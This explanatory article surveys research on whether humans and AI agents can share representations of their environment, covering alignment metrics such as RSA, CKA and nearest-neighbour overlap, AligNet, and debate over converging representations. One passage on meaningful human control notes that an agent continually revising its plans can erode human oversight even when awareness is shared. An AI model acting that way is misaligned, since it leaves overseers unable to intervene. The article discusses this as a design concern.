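# Can a Human and an AI Agent Share a Representation of Their Environment?

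## What would it mean for a person and an AI agent to share a representation?

In cognitive science and machine learning, a representation is how a person or machine organizes the information it receives. It includes which things the person or machine tells apart, which of their properties it keeps, and how it relates them to one another. Psychologists have long asked whether two people represent the world in the same way. The same question now arises for people and AI agents, which are systems that choose and carry out actions with some independence. It arises because the agent acts on one representation of the environment and the person judges the result by another.

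Suppose a robot is carrying a full mug of coffee across a desk to the person who asked for it, and the person's open laptop is on the direct route. The *state* is how the desk, mug, coffee and laptop actually are at that moment, whether or not anyone can observe it. The robot's camera and joint sensors pick up part of the state, and the person's eyes and ears pick up a different part. Each part is an *observation*. Each party forms a representation from its observations. The person's representation includes *entities*, which are things the person treats as distinct, such as the mug and the laptop. It also includes *features*, which are properties of the situation that the person keeps track of, such as the distance between the mug and the laptop.

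*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) opens with the example of a robot with a coffee mug, and the paper's notation fits that example.

| Symbol | Meaning | On the desk |
|---|---|---|
| s | the state | everything about the desk, known or not |
| o_H, o_R | the human's and the robot's observations | the view from the chair; the camera image and joint angles |
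| φ_H(o_H), φ_R(o_R) | what each makes of its observations | "mug close to laptop"; "short route, mug level" |
| r_H | the human's reward function, defined on φ_H | a low score when the mug passes over the laptop |

A reward function scores states or outcomes by how much someone wants them. People can only score what they represent, even though their preferences in principle range over states. Bobu and colleagues therefore model the person's judgement as a function r_H that takes φ_H(o_H) as its input. Two desks that the person represents identically get the same score, however different they are.

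The notation also shows that the person and the robot can differ both in what they observe and in how they represent it. A stack of books may hide the laptop from the robot's camera, so that o_R lacks something o_H contains. Or both may see the laptop, but the robot's designers may have included only the length of the route and the tilt of the mug in φ_R. A second camera would fix the first problem but not the second, and both can occur at once. The robot may also see a useful tool that the person cannot. Bobu and colleagues treat identical observations as unattainable and ask instead that the two parties make sense of their different observations in a similar way.

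### What each side consists of

In many robots, φ_R is a list of hand-written features, such as the distance from the gripper to the table. People can read such a list easily, but no designer can write down in advance everything a user might care about. A neural network instead represents each input as an *embedding*, a list of numbers, with similar inputs lying close together. The network learns from data what the numbers track, and no single number has to correspond to anything a person would name. Some robots use a graph, in which relations like "on top of" join entities like "mug" and "table".

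An agent that operates a web browser may receive a screenshot, which is a grid of pixels, or the page's underlying structure, a text listing of buttons, links and form fields with their labels. Strictly speaking, these are observations, which the model inside the agent then turns into embeddings. But the choice between them affects what information the agent receives and how prominent it is. A warning in large red type dominates the screenshot but may be one line among hundreds in the listing. The listing may also contain fields that the page never displays.

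For longer projects, the agent's side includes a written record of the task, such as code repositories, goal files and specifications. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* that a goal or plan can stay in such a record even after its significance for the work has changed.

The person's representation has a long-lived part and a momentary part. The long-lived part is a *mental model*, a working picture of how a situation, a task or another agent behaves. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews and colleagues, 2022) describes it as knowledge in long-term memory that a person can "run" to make a prediction. The person at the desk has one of coffee (it spreads, and it ruins keyboards) and one of the robot (it stops when someone shouts). Such models are simple and often inaccurate. The review repeats cognitive scientist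 Donald Norman's example of people who press the clear key on a calculator many more times than necessary.

*Situation awareness* arises only when someone applies their mental models to what they perceive in a particular situation. Mica Endsley, who introduced the concept, divides it into perceiving the relevant elements, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen next. The person sees the mug moving, understands that it is heading for the laptop, and expects it to be over the keyboard in two seconds.

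The person then plans with something smaller still, a *construal*, which is a simplified version of the situation that leaves out whatever seems irrelevant to the task. Someone about to shout a warning considers the mug, the laptop and the gap between them, but not the lamp or the mug's colour, although they see both. Of the notions on the person's side, the construal is the closest to φ_H, since Bobu and colleagues assume that people attend to what matters for the task and ignore much of the rest. Researchers cannot observe φ_H directly. Norman distinguishes a user's mental model from the researcher's model of it, and experiments produce only the researcher's model.

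### Three senses of "shared"

Sharing a representation may mean that the person and the agent receive the same information. It may instead mean that their representations have a similar structure. This is *representational alignment*, which *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines as the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree. Researchers express it in similarity scores. A third possible meaning is that each party knows what the other knows, as people do when they have built up common ground in conversation. Here, as in Lindley and colleagues' work, saying that an agent "knows" something refers only to the representations it maintains and the actions it produces.

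Any of these can hold while the other two fail. For example, the person and the robot have the same information if they watch the desk through one camera. But if φ_R contains only route length and tilt, their structures differ, and if the person assumes that any robot recognises a laptop, the person is also wrong about what the robot has registered.

In another case, the robot represents the same features as the person, including the distance from mug to laptop, but the books block its camera. It therefore relies on a map from that morning, when the laptop was at the other end of the desk. The two representations have the same entities and features but different values. Each party assumes the other has the same view, and the coffee still spills over the keyboard.

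The final case is a crude robot that detects only obstacles and their heights and has no category for laptops. The person knows this. The robot has a rule that the person can see things on the desk that its sensors miss, and that it must ask before it crosses. The person and the robot have different information and structure it differently, yet the robot asks, the person moves the laptop, and the laptop is not damaged. Accurately understanding the other party's limits can make up for a good deal of mismatch elsewhere.

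Designers of software agents have mostly worked on giving the person and the agent the same information, because files are easy to share. This seems to have brought only modest benefits so far. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and others in which context files, documents that tell an agent about a project, raised the cost of running the agent and did not generally improve its success at tasks. Lindley and colleagues argue that access to the same information does not guarantee a shared basis for action. They illustrate this with two team studies and their own working practice, but have not yet tested the framework they build on it.

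### Shared representations and shared values

Representational alignment concerns structure, while *value alignment* is the degree to which an AI system pursues what people want it to. The mug example shows how the two are connected. Suppose the direct route is 1 metre long, the detour around the laptop is 1.4 metres, and the mug stays level on both. The person wants the detour when the laptop is there and the direct route when the desk is empty. A robot that represents only length and tilt describes the routes as (1.0, level) and (1.4, level) in both cases. Any reward function it learns over those descriptions must rank the routes the same way with or without the laptop, so no amount of feedback can teach the robot the person's preference while it uses this representation.

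*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) concludes that agents must align their representation of a situation with people's before they can align their values. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026), a theoretical paper, goes further and makes aligning representations the first task of AI alignment, before any optimisation of values. According to this paper, current methods of training models on human preferences work where the representations already tacitly agree.

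The desk example supports only the weaker claim that the robot needs the distinctions the person's preferences depend on, though it may keep many others too. Bobu and colleagues include this idea in their definition. They call a robot's representation aligned if the person's representation can easily be recovered from it, with a penalty for superfluous dimensions.

There is also evidence that some kinds of learning don't require a model to represent things as people do. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) reports that computer vision models with representations either very close to people's or very far from them learned new tasks from few examples better than models in between. The paper suggests that alignment may be sufficient for this benefit without being necessary. But image labels differ from preferences, which people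 form in terms of their own representations, so the result is weaker evidence against the claim about values than it first seems.

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether agents learn human values better when they represent actions as people do. They collected people's judgements of short descriptions of actions and gave each agent a table, taken from a language model, of how similar the actions were to one another. The table was fixed, so the agent could learn only the values. In each of 1,000 rounds, the agent chose among ten actions drawn from a set of fifty, received a noisy score based on the human judgements, and applied what it learned to actions its table listed as similar. For example, an agent that loses points for stealing candy also becomes warier of worse thefts if its table lists them as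 similar. Agents whose tables were more like people's learned faster and took fewer harmful actions while learning. The paper's mathematical analysis predicts that errors grow as an agent's table diverges from people's, and that a mismatch in the similarities between new actions and those already scored does more harm than an equal mismatch among the scored ones.

Wynn and colleagues call representational alignment "helpful (although not sufficient)", and their design shows why. Every agent in the experiment tried to maximise scores given by people. A human-like table made the values easier to learn, but the agents had reason to follow those values only because of the scores. On the desk, a saboteur who wants to ruin the laptop needs the same feature as its owner, the distance from mug to keyboard. The two differ only in the sign their reward functions give that distance.

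Good behaviour is weak evidence of a shared representation. A robot that always keeps to the left edge of a desk will avoid a laptop on the right, as its owner wants, even if it doesn't represent the laptop at all. The owner may not discover this until someone moves the laptop to the left.

### How much agreement is enough?

Some researchers argue that people *ought* to have representations that fit those of the systems they use. The argument comes from work on meaningful human control, an idea from the debate on autonomous weapons. The idea is that people should stay in control of what such systems do, and so remain morally responsible for it. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) starts from two conditions set by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the moral reasons of the relevant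 people. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must have a proper moral and technical understanding of its behaviour and effects.

From these they derive four properties that a system should have. One is that humans and AI agents hold "appropriate and mutually compatible representations" of the system, its context and each other's abilities. The robot that cannot represent a laptop fails the tracking condition, because the owner's reason for keeping the laptop dry cannot affect what the robot does. If everyone responsible for the robot wrongly believes that it recognises laptops, it fails the tracing condition too. Their own example is a partly automated car whose driver believes the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control. Both representations include the driver, the car and the question of which is in control,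 so they are similar in structure, yet the combination is dangerous. Compatibility must therefore mean something other than resemblance.

Research on human teams has come to support the same view. The theory of *shared mental models*, from the early 1990s, held that teams perform better when their members have similar models of the task and of each other. There is good evidence for this. Andrews and colleagues cite a field study of 71 military combat teams in which both kinds of similarity predicted performance. But members with similar models can all be wrong, as Nancy Cooke, a researcher on team cognition, observed. And in complex work, nobody can know everything the others know.

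*Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) argues that teams should not always want their members to share awareness. In its example, a handheld gas analyser detects that fumes have crossed a threshold. A fire-fighter reads the meter and concludes that it is time to leave the building. The incident commander, who sees only that the fire-fighter has paused in a doorway, orders the crew to change tactics. Each holds different information, suited to a different job. The information is compatible, and each member has some idea of where to find what the others know.

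Recent work on AI agents has largely adopted this standard. Lindley and colleagues hold that shared mental models do not require total overlap, and *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes shared awareness as compatible and mutually informed understandings. This standard is more sensible than total overlap because the person at the desk doesn't need to know the robot's joint angles, nor the robot what a keyboard is for, provided that both expect the mug to take the same route and agree on who will stop it if something is in the way.

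There is much less evidence that compatible models improve the work of human-AI teams than there is for human teams. Andrews and colleagues (2022) found that no formulation of shared mental models for human-AI teams had yet been quantitatively linked to better performance. Narayanan and Feigh (2025) have since compared decision-making with and without mutually compatible models, and associated incompatible models with worse joint activity.

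Even a good fit may not provide the control that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want. Lou and colleagues warn that shared awareness can coexist with a substantive loss of oversight when an agent keeps revising its plans. A person may know exactly where the mug is going but be unable to stop it, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list the ability and authority to intervene as a separate requirement.

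## How can the match between two representations be measured?

The person's φ_H and the agent's φ_R have no units in common. Researchers infer a person's representation from answers to questions or from brain activity, which a scanner records as one number for each voxel, a small cube of tissue. A neural network may represent the same picture as a list of several hundred numbers. The seventh number on that list has no counterpart among the voxels or the answers, and Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) point out in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that it has none in a second network either. The representations therefore can't be correlated number by number.

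Researchers can measure the match by comparing relations among items, such as whether a sheep is closer to a wolf than to a van in each system. They can also look for a simple formula that turns one representation into the other.

An invented example shows how the methods differ. A person and a vision model compare four pictures: a white sheep, a grey wolf, a white van and a grey van. The person compares them mainly by the kind of thing pictured, and the model mainly by colour. Each ranks the six possible pairs from most similar (1) to least similar (6).

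| Pair | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| white van – grey van | 1 | 3 |
| sheep – wolf | 2 | 4 |
| wolf – grey van | 3 | 2 |
| sheep – white van | 4 | 1 |
| wolf – white van | 5 | 5 |
| sheep – grey van | 6 | 6 |

### Odd-one-out judgements

In an odd-one-out task, a person looks at three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. The choice shows which pair the person finds most similar. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, explain that this is better than asking for ratings because people don't have to interpret a rating scale the same way or be able to say how similar two things seem to them.

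To find the model's choice, researchers compute the cosine similarity between the embeddings in each of the three pairs. This similarity is highest when two embeddings point in the same direction. The picture left out of the most similar pair is the odd one out. *Odd-one-out accuracy* is the share of triplets on which the model's choice matches the person's.

For the sheep, the wolf and the white van, the person's closest pair is the sheep and the wolf, so the person picks the van as the odd one out. The model's closest pair is the sheep and the van, so it picks the wolf. They also disagree on the other three possible triplets of the four pictures, so the model's accuracy is 0 out of 4. Guessing would get about one in three right.

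A model's score should be compared with the highest achievable score as well as a baseline, because people disagree with each other. Almost everyone picks the candelabra as the odd one out from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but a knife, a table and a candelabra have no obvious answer. An earlier study collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and estimated from them that no model could exceed about 67%, so a model that scores 60% is only about 7 percentage points below the maximum.

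*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) describes the largest dataset of this kind, which has 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people about 1,854 pictures. The pictures form more than a billion triplets, so the dataset covers less than half a percent of them. Researchers estimate the missing answers by fitting an embedding to the ones they have. They give each picture a list of numbers and adjust the lists until the pairs that people kept together have similar lists. Mehta and Bonner use an embedding with 66 numbers per picture in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* (2026).

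A single odd-one-out answer doesn't record how close the decision was, so someone who hesitates for ten seconds produces the same data as someone who makes the same choice at once.

### Representational similarity analysis

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) uses all the pairs at once. It comes from neuroscience, where researchers wanted to compare brains with models, and one species with another. For each system separately, they compute the distance between every pair of items and enter the distances in a table, the *representational dissimilarity matrix*. In Nili, Wingfield and colleagues' *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (2014), this table is described as capturing which distinctions a representation emphasises and which it plays down. The RSA score is the correlation between the two tables:

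RSA(X, Y) = ρ(distances in X, distances in Y)

Here ρ is usually Spearman's correlation, which uses only the ranks of the distances. It runs from −1 (opposite order) through 0 to 1 (same order). N items give N(N − 1)/2 distances to correlate, so four pictures give six.

The squared differences between the person's and the model's ranks are 4, 4, 1, 9, 0 and 0, which sum to 18. Spearman's formula then gives 1 − (6 × 18)/(6 × 35), or about 0.49. The correlation is moderate, even though the person and the model disagreed on every triplet, because both put wolf–white van and sheep–grey van (the last two rows of the table) furthest apart. They did so because these pairs differ in both kind and colour. Among the other four pairs, the correlation is −0.8.

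RSA does not depend on which numbers in an embedding carry the information, which makes it usable across brains and networks. With Spearman's correlation, it also does not depend on the sizes of the distances, as *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) points out in a critique of similarity analysis. If the model placed the sheep and the white van ten times closer together, the score would not change. Researchers must also choose how to compute the distances, and that choice can alter the result.

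### Centred kernel alignment

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) keeps the sizes. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* as a way to compare layers and networks. Each system's embeddings form a matrix, X or Y, with one row per item. Researchers first subtract each column's average, which is the "centring". They then multiply every pair of rows together to get a table of similarities for each system, and measure how far the two tables line up. For the most common version, linear CKA, this reduces to

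CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

To apply it to the four pictures, suppose that each representation describes a picture with two numbers. The person's has ±2 for kind (animal or van) and ±1 for colour (white or grey). The model's has ±1 for kind and ±2 for colour. Some distances that differ in the table above are now equal, but the rankings are otherwise the same. YᵀX then has 8 and 8 on its diagonal, while XᵀX has 16 and 4 and YᵀY has 4 and 16. The score is 128/272, or 0.47, close to the RSA score.

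If both parties hold their preferences more strongly, with 10 in place of 2, the order of the distances and the RSA score stay the same, but CKA falls to 0.02.

Rotating an embedding or multiplying all of it by one number leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some dimensions more than others changes it. Kornblith and colleagues proved that no measure that ignores every reversible linear change, including such stretching, can distinguish representations with at least as many independent dimensions as there are items. Many network layers are that wide, which is a reason not to ignore stretching even though the next layer could easily undo it.

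A drawback of CKA and RSA is that they react to differences that may not matter. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), both are sensitive to duplicated features. A model that stores colour in four identical units has the same distances as a model that stores it in one unit at double strength, although the copies add no information. There is no neutral way to decide whether the copies make it a different representation. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that researchers have to state, as part of their claim, which changes they regard as only changes of description.

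### Nearest-neighbour overlap

Researchers can use *mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* when they are interested only in the items closest to each item. For each item, they list the k nearest items in each system, count how many appear on both lists, and divide by k. They then average over all the items. A score of 1 means that every item has the same k nearest neighbours in both systems. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used this measure in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* to compare vision models with language models, pairing pictures with their captions.

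With k = 1, the sheep's nearest neighbour is the wolf for the person and the white van for the model. The nearest neighbours of the other three pictures also differ between the person and the model, so the overlap is 0. With k = 2, the person's list for the sheep is wolf, white van, and the model's is white van, wolf. These match because order doesn't count. The lists for the other three pictures also match, so the overlap is 1.

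The jump is unusually large because there are only four items, but the score depends on k in collections of any size. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that the score must reach 1 as k approaches the size of the collection, and finds that results also change with the number of items. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both k and the number of items. The measure also ignores the distances themselves, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) observes, and it ignores everything outside the nearest-neighbor lists, so two systems could agree on every animal's nearest animals but disagree about whether animals are closer to plants or to vans.

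### Recovering one representation from the other

Bobu and colleagues take the second route. They turn their definition of alignment, easy recovery of the person's representation from the robot's, into a formula:

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ·dim(Φ_R)

- F is a matrix that converts the robot's representation into a guess at the person's. Each feature in the guess is a weighted sum of the robot's features.
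- ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² is the squared error of that guess when both parties observe the same state, each in their own way. The sum Σ runs over all the sequences of states they might observe.
- min_F means that the weights are the best available ones. The minus sign in front turns a small error into a high score.
- dim(Φ_R) is the number of dimensions in the robot's representation. The designer sets λ, the penalty for each one, to discourage features that have nothing to do with the task.

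In the desk example, φ_H might be the distance from the mug to the laptop. If φ_R contains only route length and tilt, no weighting of those two features can recover that distance, so the error stays large. Adding the distance to φ_R makes it recoverable with a single weight.

The map F has to be simple because a complicated one could recover almost anything. A large enough neural network could work out the distance from mug to laptop from a raw camera image of the desk. If F could be such a network, the raw image would count as well aligned apart from its size, even though the robot had not picked out the mug or the laptop. Training that network would also take many labelled examples from the person. Bobu and colleagues restrict F to linear maps because earlier experiments suggest that these are a good stand-in for low complexity.

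Restricting F to weighted sums is somewhat arbitrary. Suppose φ_R lists the positions of the mug and the laptop separately. The Pythagorean theorem gives the distance between them, but a weighted sum can't in general, so the robot scores lower for a representation that most engineers would call perfectly good. Neuroscientists who fit maps from models to brains have the same difficulty, and *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) reports little consensus on the right method. It proposes using the same kind of map that is needed to align one animal's brain with another's. A similar standard would suit people and agents. F could be allowed just enough flexibility to turn one person's representation into another's.

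In the example with the four pictures, doubling the model's number for kind and halving its number for colour gives exactly the person's representation. The error is therefore zero, and ψ is −2λ, the penalty for two dimensions. This pair of systems has the lowest possible odd-one-out accuracy even though the person's representation can be recovered from the model's without error. Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a more extreme case in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*. In one system, 99% of the components represent signal A and 1% represent signal B, and in the other the proportions are reversed. The two systems are very similar when measured by regression but poorly aligned when measured by RSA with ordinary distances. Both results are correct, because the systems contain the same information but differ greatly in how prominent each signal is.

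Recovery seems the more relevant test for a robot that will learn a reward function from a person, since learning can adjust the weights. The distances matter more when a model has to predict, without further teaching, which new situations resemble old ones.

Nobody can compute ψ exactly, because it sums over every possible sequence of states and contains the unobservable φ_H. Bobu and colleagues found only a few robotics studies that measured anything like it, which used distances between the representations or between the rewards learned from them.

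### What a score leaves open

Every score depends on the items. If we replace the wolf with a white goat and the white van with a grey lorry, kind and colour always go together, so the person and the colour-driven model agree on every triplet although neither has changed. Similarly, shape and texture usually go together in natural photographs. Sucholutsky and colleagues warn that this can hide differences in how people and networks recognise objects, and recommend adding items in which such features don't go together.

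Khaous and Wisniewski measured how much the choice of items affects a comparison of representations. Phoneticians can map vowels by two resonances of the vocal tract, without using any model. The researchers compared 27 representations of speech with this map. Pre-trained models matched it better than simple sound spectra did, by 0.0545 on the RSA scale. But this advantage differed by an average of 0.146 between two random selections of five English vowel categories, more than two and a half times the advantage itself. The number of categories had no measurable effect on the average advantage.

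Rankings of the 27 representations were more stable. Rankings based on two random selections of fourteen vowels had a correlation of 0.93, but this fell to 0.54 with five vowels. RSA and CKA also produced nearly the same ranking over the full set, but agreed less when the untrained networks were left out. These figures are for vowels, and the size of the effect may well be different for pictures or desks.

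The measured match also depends on which people are chosen. A pooled dataset of 12,340 people describes a sort of average person, while an agent usually works with a particular one. Sucholutsky and colleagues describe a study in which 39 groups from 15 countries repeatedly tapped back rhythms they had heard. All the groups drifted towards rhythms with simple whole-number ratios, but how strongly they favoured each rhythm varied considerably between places. A model aligned with one group's judgements would therefore be less well aligned with another's.

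A high score also doesn't show that the system uses the structure when it acts. Researchers usually take embeddings from one layer of a network, and later layers may discard the structure found there. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that RSA, like CKA, depends only on the representations being compared, so neither measures what happens to them afterwards. A robot could represent the distance from mug to laptop perfectly and ignore it when choosing a route. To test whether the robot uses that distance, researchers have to intervene, for example by altering that part of the representation and checking whether the route changes.

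One representation can predict another well even if the second predicts the first poorly. RSA, CKA and neighbour overlap give the same score whichever system comes first, but recovery can give a different score in each direction. Most studies that fit maps between models and brains measure *forward predictivity*, or how well the model's representation predicts the brain's activity. *Reverse predictivity*, or how well the brain's activity predicts the model's representation, tends to be much lower.

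Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested both directions using recordings from 168 sites in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys as they viewed 3,200 images. In the reverse direction, the monkeys' activity explained only 12% of the variation in the units of a standard vision model. When the researchers trained versions of the model with an added penalty that concentrated their activity in fewer dimensions, reverse predictivity rose to as much as 29%, though forward predictivity fell somewhat. A combined score, 2fr/(f + r), which is low whenever either the forward figure f or the reverse figure r is low, rose from about 20% to 31%. Reverse predictivity may be low partly because 168 sites are a tiny sample of the visual cortex. But the recordings can't account for the whole shortfall, because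 changing the model alone reduced it.

The measure ψ tests only how well the person's representation can be predicted from the robot's, although its penalty on dimensions discourages some of the extra information the robot might carry. In the desk example, a good score would show that the robot represents the distance the person cares about. If the robot's representation were hard to predict from the person's, that would suggest the robot also tracks things the person doesn't, such as the glare on the laptop's screen. If the robot's route depends on the glare, someone watching the mug will have trouble working out why it turned.

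## Do people and AI systems divide the world into the same things?

People sort things at several levels at once. They see a golden retriever as a dog, an animal and a living thing, and can compare two pictures at any of these levels. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (*Nature*, November 2025) reports as its central finding that vision models match people best on the most specific categories. The models place dog breeds near one another, but they relate dogs to fish much less systematically because the two look so different.

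Real vision models can therefore behave much like the invented model that compared sheep and vans by colour. One standard image classifier places lizards near certain plants and fruits that resemble them in texture, colour or background. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a cat and a starfish. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture.

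The researchers tested each level separately with a new dataset called Levels, which contains odd-one-out answers from 473 people. Its coarse triplets contain three broadly different things, its fine triplets contain three things from one category, and its boundary triplets contain two things from one category and one from another. The image classifier matched people's majority answer on only 36% of the coarse triplets, barely better than guessing.

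### How AligNet works

The largest dataset of human answers covers only 1,854 pictures, which limits how well training a model directly on those answers can remedy the problem. Lampinen and Greff report that powerful models overfit to so few pictures and lose many of their earlier skills. Their team's method, AligNet, instead uses the human answers to build a model that stands in for people, then trains other models on its judgements.

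The stand-in, or *teacher*, is a large vision model whose own weights stay fixed. The researchers fit only a matrix W and a list of numbers b, which turn each embedding x into Wx + b. A triplet has three possible closest pairs, and a statistical model of the human data gives each pair a probability p. The similarities between the transformed embeddings give each pair a probability q. The researchers choose W and b to minimise

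Σ p · log(p / q)

summed over the three pairs and averaged over the triplets. This quantity is zero only if the two sets of probabilities match. If people would split 50%, 40% and 10% over the three pairs, the teacher learns that the choice is close as well as which pair wins. A penalty keeps W near a plain rescaling, which would leave every picture's neighbours unchanged, so that the teacher keeps the fine distinctions it already has.

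The researchers then run the teacher on about a million photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. They group its embeddings into clusters and draw triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher outputs its three probabilities for each triplet. This produces millions of artificial judgements, covering a much wider variety of pictures than people have judged.

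In the last step, the researchers fine-tune other models, the *students*, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. All of a student's weights can change, though a penalty discourages large departures from their original values. The students' agreement with people on Levels rose most on the coarse triplets:

| Type of triplet | Before AligNet | After AligNet | One person against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
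| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Student models can score higher than people because the target is the majority answer, and individuals often disagree with the majority. The student models also became uncertain about the same triplets as people. On coarse triplets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 before fine-tuning to about 0.5 after it.

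The teacher matched 61.7% of human choices in the original dataset, where the ceiling is about 67%, and the students inherit its mistakes. But the answers in Levels are new human judgements, so the students' gains there can't come only from agreeing with the teacher.

AligNet also made the models more robust. The researchers gave four models a single labelled example of each category in ten image collections, and accuracy improved in 32 of the 40 combinations of model and collection. This may be because a model that groups lizards with animals can learn more about animals from one picture of a lizard. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify but people don't.

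### Context, coarse training and reasons

An AligNet student still gives each picture one fixed embedding, whereas people compare things differently in different contexts. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser et al., 2026) illustrates this with pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. With no context, a model may pick the dog as the odd one out, since the other two are vehicles. When people also see a picture of a deer, they pick the canoe, since the dog and cart pictures both contain animals.

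Born and colleagues trained a small network to turn the context picture into a matrix A, and computed the similarity of two pictures with embeddings x and y as xᵀAy. The matrix strengthens some directions in the embedding and weakens others, so a deer in the context picture can make "contains an animal" count for more. This method predicted people's choices up to 15% better than a version without context. It also improved models already aligned with AligNet, so context is still useful with a better fixed embedding.

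Born and colleagues use only another picture as context and leave goals to future work. A person's goal should matter at least as much. For example, a person groups a mug with the plates when clearing a desk, but with the vase and the watering can when protecting a laptop.

Mehta and Bonner made representations more human-like without training on any similarity judgements. They took a trained network's embeddings of the ImageNet photographs, found the three directions along which the embeddings varied most, and split the photographs at the median of each, producing eight broad groups. They then trained new networks from scratch only to assign photographs to these groups.

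The new networks matched people's similarity judgements better than any other model tested, including CLIP and DINOv3, which learned from far more data. The network trained on eight groups was closer to people's judgements than the same network trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories for 82% of the 1,854 concepts. Training on eight hand-made groups, based on whether a thing is natural or artificial, large or small, and found indoors or outdoors, also produced a better match than training on the usual categories.

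This suggests that the usual training objective partly causes the poor match at the coarse level. A network that has to tell a thousand categories apart gains nothing from grouping animals together. But a network can't learn to recognise particular kinds of thing from only eight groups, as Mehta and Bonner acknowledge. A robot on a desk needs to tell a laptop from a tray as well as a living thing from an object.

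E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, tried to teach multimodal models, which process both pictures and text, why people choose as they do. They used the 66-number embedding fitted to people's choices, in which most dimensions have a natural reading, such as "metallic". For each triplet, they removed one dimension at a time and noted which removal changed the predicted choice most. A language model then wrote a short rationale based on that dimension, and they fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3-VL on the choices and rationales.

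The fine-tuned models matched people's choices on 56.2% to 57.0% of about 450,000 new triplets. They did better than the original models, whether or not the original models reasoned before answering, but well below the 61.7% of AligNet's teacher, which was tested on different triplets. The largest model improved from 53.2% to 57.6% on one general benchmark and fell from 87.4% to 83.9% on another. The rationales are reconstructions, since the people who made the choices never gave their reasons. A model may therefore learn to give a plausible reason that no participant had.

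### Do capable models converge on one representation?

These methods all change how a model is trained. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that some convergence happens without them. It proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations approach one shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so a network that learns enough from either should arrive at the same structure. The main evidence was that nearest-neighbour overlap between vision models and language models grew with the language models' capability.

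Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that larger models can score higher by chance. Larger models usually have longer embeddings, and when embeddings contain many numbers relative to the number of items, CKA is well above zero even for two sets of random numbers. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 30 and 40 layers allow 1,200 comparisons, and the best of 1,200 will be higher by luck than the best of 100.

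To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and recomputed the score, including the search for the best layers. They repeated this many times and took as their threshold τ the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceeded. The corrected score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the score is below τ. Suppose two small models score 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, and two large ones score 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30. The corrected scores are 0.33 and 0.29, so what looked like an increase with size has become a decrease.

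Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. With ten neighbours, the overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 1%, regardless of the length of the embeddings. The models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods.

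Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove a global trend. The pair of layers with the highest chance similarity sets the threshold, and it may not be the pair with the best real match. If the threshold grows faster than the score, as in the example above, the trend disappears or reverses.

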